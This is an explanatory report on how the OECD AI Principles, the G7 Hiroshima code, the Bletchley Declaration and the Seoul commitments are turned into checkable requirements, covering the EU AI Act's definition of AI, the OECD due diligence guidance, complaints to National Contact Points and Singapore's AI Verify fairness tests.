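# How voluntary international AI principles become operational requirements

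## The four texts and what counts as a requirement

Voluntary AI principles are statements by governments or companies about how people should build and use artificial intelligence, with no legal duty to follow them. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University counted 634 such programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. They report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that only about 30% publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation.

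Four texts have become common points of reference between countries: the OECD AI Principles, the G7's Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. None is legally binding. Their practical effect depends on what ministries, standards bodies, purchasing officials and companies did with them, and in particular on whether anyone turned their wording into tasks that an outsider could check.

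### The OECD AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of 38 mostly high-income countries that compares and coordinates economic policy. Its governing Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. This was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the following month G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it.

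More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities wrote the early draft over four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. Government delegates then revised and approved it. South Korea chaired both stages. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports, based on one anonymous interview with a government representative, that the chairman steered the debate towards a text the United States could accept. By 2024 the Recommendation had 47 adherents, nine of them from outside the OECD.

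Its first part contains five values:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law (fairness and privacy come under this heading)
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The rest consists of five recommendations to governments, on research funding, data and computing infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation.

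The text is addressed mainly to the governments that adhere to it, though the Council also "calls on" all AI actors, meaning anyone with an active role in building or running an AI system, to put the five values into practice. The usual verb is "should", often with a qualifier such as "as appropriate" or "where feasible and useful". Sometimes the wording is weaker, as when governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research. The OECD classes its Recommendations as not legally binding, but they carry a political commitment and the expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement them".

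An OECD committee writes guidance on the Recommendation and reports to the Council on how well it is working. The committee's 2024 report led the Council to revise the text that May, adding material on misuse, misinformation, environmental sustainability and the ability to override or shut down a system safely. An earlier revision, in November 2023, changed only the definition of an AI system. The next report is due within five years of the latest revision, and later ones at least every ten years. The Recommendation does not require individual governments to report on their own conduct.

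### The Hiroshima code

The G7 brings together Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. Japan held the presidency in 2023, and at their May summit in Hiroshima the leaders set up a process on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. On 30 October 2023 it yielded the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Governments wrote this code for other people to follow, namely companies, universities and public bodies that develop the most advanced systems. In condensed form its 11 actions are:

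1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and deployment, using internal and independent external testing.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publicly report what systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate.
4. Work towards sharing information and reporting incidents across industry, government, civil society and academia.
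5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Develop watermarking or other means of identifying AI-generated content, where technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research and investment to reduce societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise systems that address major challenges such as climate, health and education.
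10. Advance international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code is much more concrete than the OECD values. Under the first action, for instance, developers are to consider whether a system lowers the barriers to chemical or biological weapons, helps in cyberattacks, or can make copies of itself. But the verbs vary in strength. Organisations "should" do some things, "are encouraged" to do others, and in a few places "commit". "Commit" is an odd word in a document the developers did not write, because a company makes the commitment only if it chooses to endorse the code.

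The G7 members promised to keep the code under review and to propose monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD and others. They also left each jurisdiction free to apply the actions in its own way. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the members asked the OECD in 2024, under Italy's presidency, to devise a way of monitoring voluntary adoption. That request led to the Hiroshima reporting framework, a public questionnaire for organisations.

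### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after the G7 published its code, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

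The declaration is short and focuses on "frontier AI", the governments' term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or loss of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. Their joint agenda is to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them, and have each country develop its own risk-based policies, including better evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government.

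Governments thus wrote the text mainly for themselves. They "affirm" and "recognise", and they "resolve" mostly to cooperate. They go no further with developers than affirming their "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraging them to be open about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The text has no list of actions and no reporting duty, and its only dated follow-up is a statement that governments look forward to meeting again in 2024.

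### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted that meeting in Seoul in May 2024, and governments signed the Seoul Declaration there. A separate text concerns companies. The two hosts announced it on 21 May, and the policy archive AGORA reproduces it as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, bringing the total to 20.

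The companies accepted eight commitments under three outcomes:

| Outcome | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Companies identify, assess and manage risks | I. Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment. II. Set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them. III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds. IV. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it. V. Keep investing in the ability to do all this. |
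| Companies are accountable | VI. Maintain internal governance, with assigned roles and enough resources to honour I to V. |
| Companies are transparent to outsiders | VII. Publish how they carry out I to VI, except where this would raise risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. VIII. Explain what part outsiders, such as governments and academics, play in assessing risks, if any. |

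This text uses the firmest verbs of the four, "undertake" and "will", probably because the companies were speaking for themselves. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it handles severe risks, by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised to explain publicly any later change of approach, but they did not appoint a monitor or agree to any penalty.

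### Soft law and operational requirements

All four texts are soft law. Gary Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* applies the term to instruments that contain substantive expectations but "are not directly enforceable by government". Governments can agree on such a text quickly, while they are still unsure how the technology will develop, and can revise it without a new treaty. But someone must then turn it into definite requirements. Natorski finds that states still do most of this work in international AI forums, where companies and civil society take part in consultations but governments have the final say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation. The Seoul commitments are a partial exception because the companies write the implementing documents themselves.

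An operational requirement is a duty that specifies who must do what and by when, in a form someone else can check. It need not be legally binding. A voluntary pledge to publish a document by a given date can meet this definition, while a statute that only tells companies to act "responsibly" does not, because compliance is almost impossible to check. A penalty gives people a reason to comply, but a duty can be checked without one.

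Transparency, the third OECD value, shows how a principle differs from a requirement. Under the OECD text, AI actors "should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems" and provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". A software supplier, a hospital and a bank are all AI actors if they help to build or run a system, and the wording does not settle which of them has to inform whom, or when. Any of them could claim to have complied, and an inspector would have little basis for disputing it. The table compares this wording with the matching passages in two of the other texts and, in the last row, with an invented rule that has all the parts of a requirement.

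| Source | Who | What they produce | By when | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD value on transparency | All AI actors | "Meaningful information" | No date | None |
| G7 code, action 3 | Developers of advanced AI | A transparency report covering safety evaluations, limitations, risks and test results | For each new "significant" release | None |
| Seoul commitments | The companies that signed | A published safety framework | The next summit | None |
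| Invented rule | Any company releasing a model above a set size | A report with listed contents, on its website | The day of release | A fine from a named regulator |

The publication deadline is the only part of the Seoul pledge that comes close to being an operational requirement, because anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published the promised document. The document's quality is harder to judge, although the signatories wrote that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

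A requirement can be far easier to check than the principle above it in the table and still cover only a small part of what the principle was for. The OECD meant transparency largely for the people affected by AI systems. They should know when they are dealing with one, be able to understand its output where that is feasible, and have enough information to challenge a decision that harms them. A safety framework on severe risks informs governments, researchers and the press about how a company handles its most capable models, but it doesn't tell a person turned down for a loan by an algorithm that AI was involved, or help them understand or challenge the decision.

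### Three grades of link

A rule that looks like an earlier principle may or may not come from it. The evidence for a link is graded *cited* if the rule refers to the principle, *acknowledged* if its drafters say they used the principle, and *resembling* if the two are alike but nobody has said why.

The Hiroshima code cites the OECD AI Principles as a text it builds on, and the wording supports this. Both texts ask for traceability "in relation to datasets, processes and decisions", differing only by a comma. The Seoul commitments don't mention Bletchley, but a UK government press release described them as "building on Bletchley agreements". This acknowledgement is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because a host government has an interest in presenting its summits as a sequence. Citations should be read with some care too, since drafters can refer to a well-known text without having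 taken anything from it.

Resemblance is the grade most likely to mislead. For example, similar wording in the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments could easily suggest that the companies in Seoul borrowed from the G7. Both texts call for public reporting on "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", address insider threats to "proprietary and unreleased model weights" (the files that contain a trained model), and refer to the "world's greatest challenges".

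An older source may explain the likeness between the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary pledges to the US government, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). A summary by ANSI (2023), the American standards institute, includes research on societal risks and the use of AI for "society's greatest challenges". Inflection AI, which made the pledges and later signed in Seoul, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House". A UK government paper that predates the Seoul summit listed six safety processes that leading companies had accepted in July 2023, and it already described risk thresholds set in advance and readiness to pause development. The likeness is therefore about what one would expect if both texts drew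 on the same American pledges and involved some of the same companies, even if neither text drew directly on the other.

Shared drafters also make it hard to trace influence between soft law and statute. The European Commission helped to write the Hiroshima code while EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. The Commission described the two as consistent in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*. Where they match, the idea may have come from either text, or the same officials may have taken it to both negotiations. Principles can also change under outside influence, as when the OECD changed a word in its definition of an AI system partly to align with other international processes.

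People who face the same problem often arrive at similar rules independently. In its 2023 review of how countries were implementing the OECD AI Principles, the OECD counted 17 national ethical frameworks and sets of AI principles that "align with" its own, and it gave examples of policies under each value. One of its examples for transparency is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016, three years before the OECD AI Principles existed. The OECD noted that data protection law already contained transparency provisions, so it was not claiming credit for the regulation, but this example shows that the list is not a record of the principles' influence.

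## The OECD principles in national law and policy

Lawmakers have borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system more directly than any other part of the Recommendation. The definition specifies which software the Recommendation covers, but it imposes no duties. A legislature can use it in the same way, to set a law's scope before stating what developers and users must do.

### The definition of an AI system

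The OECD's first definition of an AI system dates from 2019. Its member countries approved a revised version in November 2023, and the OECD published the edits with its reasons. The table compares both versions with Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, which dates from June 2024, and Article 2 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Its parliamentary assembly, PACE, calls the convention the first international treaty of its kind.

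| Clause | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Unchanged | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| How it works | No clause | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
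| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence", otherwise as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Different systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2023 |
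| Adaptiveness | No clause | Different systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | As OECD 2023 |

The new clause on objectives widened the definition. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that a large language model fell outside it, because nobody writes the model's objectives down. The model acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers steer the training. The OECD's examples of systems with implicit objectives were ChatGPT and a self-driving car that follows programmed traffic rules without "knowing" that they exist to protect lives.

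Other edits changed little. Adding "content" makes clear that the definition covers generative AI but does not widen it, because the OECD regards content as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too. It gave no reason for changing "influencing" to "can influence", though the new wording makes it slightly clearer that a system need not have affected anything yet.

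The clause on inference matters most for distinguishing AI from ordinary software. The OECD explains that a system infers when it computes an output by passing input through one or more models and their underlying algorithms, as a neural network does when it labels an image from its pixels. The input can include rules as well as data. Read broadly, this covers much conventional software. That does little harm in a recommendation, but under the AI Act, who faces legal duties and possible fines depends on the definition. EU legislators therefore added a narrower reading in recital 12, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. They wrote that inference goes beyond basic data processing, and that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules people have written.

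In 2023 the OECD dropped the phrase "operate with varying levels" of autonomy from its definition of an AI system because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. EU legislators kept the phrase and moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence of their definition, where both look like conditions that a system has to meet. In the OECD and Council of Europe definitions, the two terms appear in a separate sentence about how systems differ from one another.

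The European Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system in February 2025. It interpreted the word "may" in the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness" to mean that a system can qualify without learning after release. It took autonomy to require some independence from human involvement, which rules out systems that people operate entirely by hand. It also listed four kinds of software that generally fall outside the definition's inference requirement: tools that speed up mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (such as a chess program that searches moves with a fixed scoring rule) and simple statistical predictions.

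In its guidelines, the Commission mentioned linear and logistic regression when discussing optimisation. Regression fits a formula to past data, and banks have used it for decades to score loan applicants. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The guidelines leave some doubt about which regression-based credit scores fall outside the Act, and they do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice of the EU may have to decide.

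### Who copied whom

Some of the wording that the OECD and EU texts share appeared in EU drafts first. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed "content" among an AI system's outputs two years before the OECD did, and the European Parliament's June 2023 version already had "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". The OECD wrote that its revision was a chance to align its definition with policy processes elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan, and that this would reinforce its own "foundational position". When the new wording came out, Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to incorporate it. The two institutions seem to have been converging on a shared text, and the OECD's adoption seems to have made it easier for EU negotiators to settle on that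 wording.

The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI convention says that the drafters drew their definition of an AI system from the OECD's revised one. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act acknowledges its link to the OECD's work less precisely, calling for close alignment with the work of international organisations on AI without naming the OECD. In the United States, Congress copied the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the statute kept the phrase "human-defined objectives" after the OECD revised its definition.

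The OECD (2026) lists the AI Act, the Council of Europe convention, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and a guide by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as texts that adopt its definition, refer to it or depart from it only slightly. The wording is indeed similar, but the same software may not count as AI everywhere, because each adopter interprets the definition for itself. The OECD (2024) states that its March 2024 explanatory memorandum is meant to describe what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation". The Commission's guidelines explain what counts as one under EU law.

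### Why fairness and accountability had to be rewritten

A government can easily adopt an existing definition of AI, because doing so requires no regulator or budget and the definition alone obliges nobody to change anything. Using the same definition as other countries also helps companies, since one selling in ten markets would otherwise have to work out separately for each market whether its product is AI.

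Fairness is different because the word leaves the hard choices open. For a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, fairness might mean that the model approves the same share of applicants in every group, that it wrongly rejects creditworthy people at the same rate in every group, or that a given score implies the same chance of repayment in every group. If groups repay at different rates, a model generally cannot meet all three standards at once. Someone has to choose among them, and also decide which groups count, what evidence the bank must keep and who may inspect it. Countries' discrimination laws already answer some of these questions in different ways, so a rule that only told banks to be fair would either add nothing to those laws or conflict with them.

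EU legislators turned the OECD value of fairness into a procedure. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. The standard for judging the result comes from existing law. The Act implements accountability partly through Article 17, which requires a documented quality management system. Compliance with these duties is much easier to inspect than adherence to the OECD values, but the duties are narrower and apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. An inspector who finds the right documents in order still does not know whether anyone received a fair decision.

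The Act's ethical principles are less clearly linked to the OECD than its definition is. For these principles, the preamble refers to guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in April 2019, a month before the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation. The Act and the OECD text are similar on fairness and accountability, but without confirmation from a drafter, that similarity does not establish that the Act drew on the OECD text.

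Governments elsewhere put the same value into quite different forms. The OECD's examples of national policies on human-centred values and fairness include a Korean self-checklist on personal information, a Dutch impact assessment for fundamental rights and algorithms, and a "Trustworthy AI Stamp" in Türkiye. The OECD groups these under one heading, although a checklist that a developer fills in privately places very different demands on people than a seal that customers can look for.

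### Counting what governments did

The OECD has published two reviews of how countries carried out the Recommendation. The 2021 review, *State of implementation of the OECD AI Principles*, covered only the five recommendations to governments. The OECD based it on meetings of its expert group on national policies, held between February 2020 and April 2021, and on a database of national AI strategies that it ran with the European Commission. The second review (OECD, 2023) appeared in October 2023 and also covered the five values.

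In both cases the evidence came from governments' own reports to the OECD. By May 2023 they had reported more than 930 policy initiatives in 71 jurisdictions, and the database held over 50 national strategies and government-wide initiatives, compared with only a few national strategies in 2017. On fairness and human-centred values, the OECD found mainly non-binding guidelines, and only some countries had developed human rights impact assessments or quality seals. On accountability, it found codes of conduct for particular sectors, such as health care, and some independent bodies to audit algorithms. Germany and Canada had set up observatories to follow their AI strategies, and Colombia had an online platform for monitoring its ethical framework, but the OECD called such mechanisms "still scarce".

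These numbers show that AI policy spread quickly after 2019. They are much weaker evidence of the Recommendation's effect, and almost no evidence of whether developers or users of AI behaved differently. One difficulty is that the count mixes very different things, from the Lithuanian road traffic law to the AWS Young Builders Challenge, a contest in India named after Amazon's cloud business. It also includes proposals, such as Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the OECD listed under both transparency and accountability but which lapsed in January 2025 without passing Parliament.

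Even a law in force would be only initial evidence that the OECD principles had affected conduct. To show that a fairness guideline changed conduct, a researcher would need to know how many organisations followed it, what they did before, and whether the people affected got better decisions. Many countries were writing AI strategies around 2019 for reasons of industrial policy, so it would also help to know what the government would have done without the OECD. Governments also have some incentive to describe their initiatives favourably, because the reviews present them as examples of good practice.

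The OECD has since produced a more systematic measure, the OECD.AI Index, published on 19 February 2026 (OECD, 2026). The index combines indicators from the OECD's AI Policy Observatory with newly developed ones to assess national AI capabilities and progress on the Recommendation. The OECD built it around the Recommendation's five policy areas for governments. To produce a composite index like this one, statisticians put indicators with different units on a common scale, weight them and add them up, so a country's score depends partly on which indicators they chose and how heavily they weighted them.

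Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, NRAT (2026), reports that the OECD calculated the index for 2023 and 2024, tested how robust and sensitive the scores were, and found large differences between countries and between components. An overall score can therefore hide a country's strength in one area and weakness in another. The index is also limited as a measure of the values, because fairness, transparency and accountability are not among its five areas. A government could raise its score by funding laboratories and computing centres while doing nothing for a person whom an algorithm had treated unfairly.

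### The 2026 due diligence guidance

The *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* is the OECD's most detailed attempt to turn its values into tasks for companies. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* dates its publication to 19 February 2026, the same day as the index. The guidance joins the AI Principles to the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, in which governments have since 1976 recommended how companies should behave on matters such as labour, human rights, the environment and bribery. The link to the AI Principles is graded as cited. When the OECD Council revised the Recommendation in May 2024, it told its digital policy committee to write further practical guidance on implementing it, and the OECD presents this document as a result.

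Due diligence here means the process by which a company finds out what harm it may be causing or assisting, deals with it and accounts for what it did. The OECD addresses three groups of companies: suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and capital, companies that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems, and companies in any industry that use them. It sets out six steps, which the OECD illustrates with long lists of practical examples:

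1. Embed responsible conduct in policy and management. A company commits to the AI Principles, makes senior managers and the board responsible, and sets risk tolerances that trigger closer examination.
2. Identify and assess harm. It keeps a register of its AI systems, screens new ones (with a short questionnaire, for instance) and looks hard at those that seem risky. It then ranks the risks by severity and likelihood.
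3. Cease, prevent and mitigate harm. Measures include checking data quality, testing a system by attacking it, releasing it in stages and suspending it if serious harm is imminent. The company also presses its suppliers and customers to act, and ends the relationship as a last resort.
4. Track results. It reviews or audits its own measures and checks whether business partners have carried out theirs.
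5. Communicate. It publishes its policies, the main risks it found, how it ranked them and what it did, with due regard for commercial confidentiality.
6. Provide remedy, or cooperate in it. It tries to put people back where they would have been without the harm, through compensation, an apology or withdrawal of the system, among other means.

The severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and how reversible it is. A company must also determine whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or only has a business link to whoever did, because its responsibility depends on which applies. In a hypothetical OECD example, a company sells worker-monitoring software that flags employees who often criticise their employer. A customer with a record of unlawful union-busting uses it to identify and dismiss organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because it designed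 a product likely to be misused, left out adequate safeguards and sold it to a customer whose record made the misuse more likely. If a university obtains the same software for a productivity study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to expect this.

This is far more specific than "AI actors should be accountable", but it is still not an operational requirement. The OECD says its examples are not an exhaustive checklist, expects effort in proportion to a company's size and calls due diligence "a standard of improvement", not perfection. The guidance sets no deadlines and, unlike the Hiroshima reporting framework with its public questionnaire, gives companies no form to complete. Two companies could therefore follow it in good faith and show an outsider evidence that has very little in common.

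The OECD's clearest addition concerns remedy. For each step, the OECD prints a table of matching provisions in other laws and frameworks. The AI Act and the Hiroshima code appear in most of these tables but not in the one for remedy, whose entries include the EU's directive on corporate due diligence, the United Nations principles on business and human rights, and Singapore's AI Verify tests. The AI Act does let people complain to a supervisory authority, which is different from getting compensation from the company. The OECD says its approach closes gaps in other frameworks on remedy and on consulting the people affected.

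OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that took part in the consultations, complains in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance fails to identify the many harms AI can do to people and the environment, and has too little on repressive governments as users of AI. The OECD had chosen what it calls a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the guidance would not date. As a result, a worker or campaigner cannot point to a listed harm and say that the company should have looked for it. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a notice from the Australian body that promotes the guidelines, announced an online tool for mid-2026 to help companies understand AI risks and compare national frameworks, which may supply some of the missing detail.

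### Complaints to National Contact Points

Every government that adheres to the guidelines for multinational companies must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and hears complaints that a company has not observed them. There are 52 of these offices. Any individual or organisation from any country can complain about a company operating in or from the contact point's country. OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) describes five stages for handling a complaint. First, the contact points of the countries concerned agree on who will lead. The lead office then decides whether the complaint deserves further examination and, if so, offers to mediate. It then publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations or a finding that the company failed to observe the guidelines, and later follows up.

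The OECD's new guidance on due diligence for AI could give people a place to bring complaints related to the AI Principles, which has been missing since 2019. A complaint would have to allege a breach of the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, because the national contact points that handle complaints have no mandate over the principles themselves. But the 2023 revision of those guidelines extended due diligence to harm connected with technology, and the new guidance explains what that involves for AI. The OECD expects contact points to draw on the guidance when they decide cases, and OECD Watch advises civil society groups to cite it in their complaints.

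At least one complaint about algorithmic decisions has gone through the whole process. In April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers complained to the Dutch contact point about Uber, including how it blocked and deactivated drivers. Mediation never began because the parties could not agree on its terms. In May 2025 the contact point found that Uber had failed to observe the guidelines. Its deactivation practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and grievance procedures, especially given the risks of algorithmic decision-making and the alleged racial bias. Uber had also not done enough due diligence on drivers' earnings or properly involved drivers in decisions that affected them. The contact point made recommendations and committed to follow up a year later.

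The complaint predates the 2023 revision and the AI guidance, and it concerns a company that used algorithms to manage people, not a developer of AI models. The published figures do not show how many other complaints involve AI. Contact points received 120 cases in 2025, more than double the previous record, and 13 of them concerned the information and communication sector. The OECD includes social media and AI companies in that sector, but a complaint in it might be about wages or tax.

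The contact point complaint process has serious limits as a route to remedy. The Uber complaint took just over four years. Contact points can publish findings and recommendations but cannot fine a company or order it to pay anyone. A company can also reject their findings, as the clothing retailer Shein did when the French contact point ruled against it in September 2025. Among cases closed in 2025, contact points had accepted 39% of those from individuals for further examination, compared with 86% of those from non-governmental organisations. Someone harmed by an algorithm's decision would probably need an organisation with legal expertise to bring the case.

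## Singapore's AI Verify and the conversion of principles into tests

The OECD's due diligence guidance gives companies many examples but no form to complete. Singapore's government supplied one in AI Verify, a checklist and free software that a company or an outside assessor can use to examine the company's AI system. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes digital industries, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) developed it. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they consulted companies including Google, Microsoft and DBS Bank, released a trial version in May 2022 and made it open source in June 2023. The foundation is an IMDA subsidiary that works with industry on AI testing.

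### Where the principles came from

PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), a note that predates AI Verify's launch, sets out 12 ethical principles and describes them as common to prominent frameworks, including those of the OECD and the EU. It does not explicitly say that any were borrowed from the OECD. The current checklist, IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025), provides stronger evidence of borrowing for one principle, as its passage on inclusive growth follows the OECD's 2019 text almost word for word. For the other principles, the evidence is the 2021 note's general acknowledgement and their resemblance to the OECD's principles.

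The current edition has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. It divides some OECD values into several principles, so "robustness, security and safety" becomes three. It has no heading for human rights, democratic values or the rule of law, although the checklist covers fairness and privacy.

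### From a principle to a report

AI Verify uses two kinds of check: technical tests, in which software computes a measure, and process checks, in which the company produces documents. Fairness illustrates how principles are converted into checks because AI Verify applies both kinds to it.

1. **Statement.** AI "should not result in unintended and inappropriate discrimination against individuals or groups".
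2. **Criterion.** IMDA breaks the statement into 11 desired outcomes. The first is a quantitative comparison of the model's predictions with the "ground truth", meaning what turned out to be correct.
3. **Check.** For that outcome the company runs a technical test. It chooses a fairness measure, and the software computes how far error rates differ between groups. Another outcome has a process check: where feasible, the company consults affected communities on the right definition of fairness and keeps the correspondence as evidence.
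4. **Report.** For each check the assessor ticks "yes", "no" or "N/A" and explains the answer if necessary. The software can then generate a report for developers, managers and business partners.

The drafters originally also planned to set a threshold, or acceptable value, for each measure. They wrote in 2021 that thresholds "often do not exist" from industry or regulators, and that they hoped to develop some. The 2025 edition still has no general pass marks. When a company tests a generative AI system, for instance, its own product managers and risk staff decide whether the scores are acceptable. Readers of the report see the scores and have to judge for themselves whether they are good enough.

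### Which principles have technical tests

Only four of AI Verify's 11 principles have technical tests, and those tests make up five of its roughly 110 checks. IMDA distinguishes between generative AI and "traditional" AI, such as a model that classifies loan applicants.

| Principle | Technical test for traditional AI | Technical test for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | How much each input contributes to the predictions | None |
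| Robustness | Accuracy with and without noise added to the data | Benchmark scores before and after changes to the prompts, such as typing errors |
| Fairness | Differences in error rates between groups | Benchmarks and deliberate attacks that try to draw out harmful statements about people or groups |
| Safety | None | Benchmarks and deliberate attacks that look for false or toxic output, among other harms |
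| The other seven | None | None |

Under AI Verify, a company only has to show documents for transparency, reproducibility, security, data governance, accountability, human oversight and inclusive growth. Some of these documents record tests, such as the reproducibility check, in which the company runs the model several times on the same input and checks that the answers stay within limits it has set. Many others record only that a policy or committee exists. An assessor can confirm that a company has an AI governance committee with members from its legal, risk and data science teams without finding out whether the committee has ever stopped a project.

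One transparency check serves the OECD's purpose of informing the people affected. When AI makes or materially influences a decision, the company should tell them that an automated system was involved and which factors led to the decision. The evidence for this check is a record of the company's communication, and the assessor does not have to ask whether applicants understood it or whether any of them got a wrong decision changed.

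Technical tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork, but each covers only a small part of its principle. The explainability test might show that income influenced a lending model more than age. That helps the lender's data scientists find a suspicious input, but it does not tell an applicant why they were refused. Unlike the traditional fairness test, the one for generative AI checks for harmful statements about groups, so a chatbot could pass it while consistently giving one group worse financial advice.

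### A fairness example with two answers

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, its model approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants and 10% of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 400 | 240 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 50 | 70 |
| All approved | 450 (45%) | 310 (31%) |
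| Share of approved applicants who are creditworthy | 89% | 77% |

One possible test compares true positive rates, the share of creditworthy people in each group whom the model approves. Both groups score 80%, so the model passes. Another test compares overall approval rates and requires one group's rate to be at least four fifths of the other's. The model fails this test because the ratio is 31 to 45, or about 0.69. The *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists both measures among its examples, the second under the name "disparate impact", but does not include the four-fifths cut-off, which comes from US guidance on hiring. It also lists a measure that compares the figures in the last row of the table, and the model would fail an equality test on that too.

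The principle does not determine which test's result should count. The argument for the first test is that it requires creditworthy people in both groups to have the same chance of a loan. The main argument for the second is that creditworthiness may reflect past discrimination, for example in wages, and a model that reproduces differences in creditworthiness between the groups passes the disadvantage on. The choice therefore depends on whether the lender should answer for inequalities it did not create, which software cannot decide.

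The lender could pass both tests by approving 50 more applicants from group B who are not creditworthy. Group B's approval rate would rise to 36%, exactly four fifths of group A's 45%, and the true positive rates would stay equal. But the model would approve 17% of the uncreditworthy applicants in group B, compared with 10% in group A. It would fail a third measure on the list, equal false positive rates, and more people in group B would have loans they might be unable to repay.

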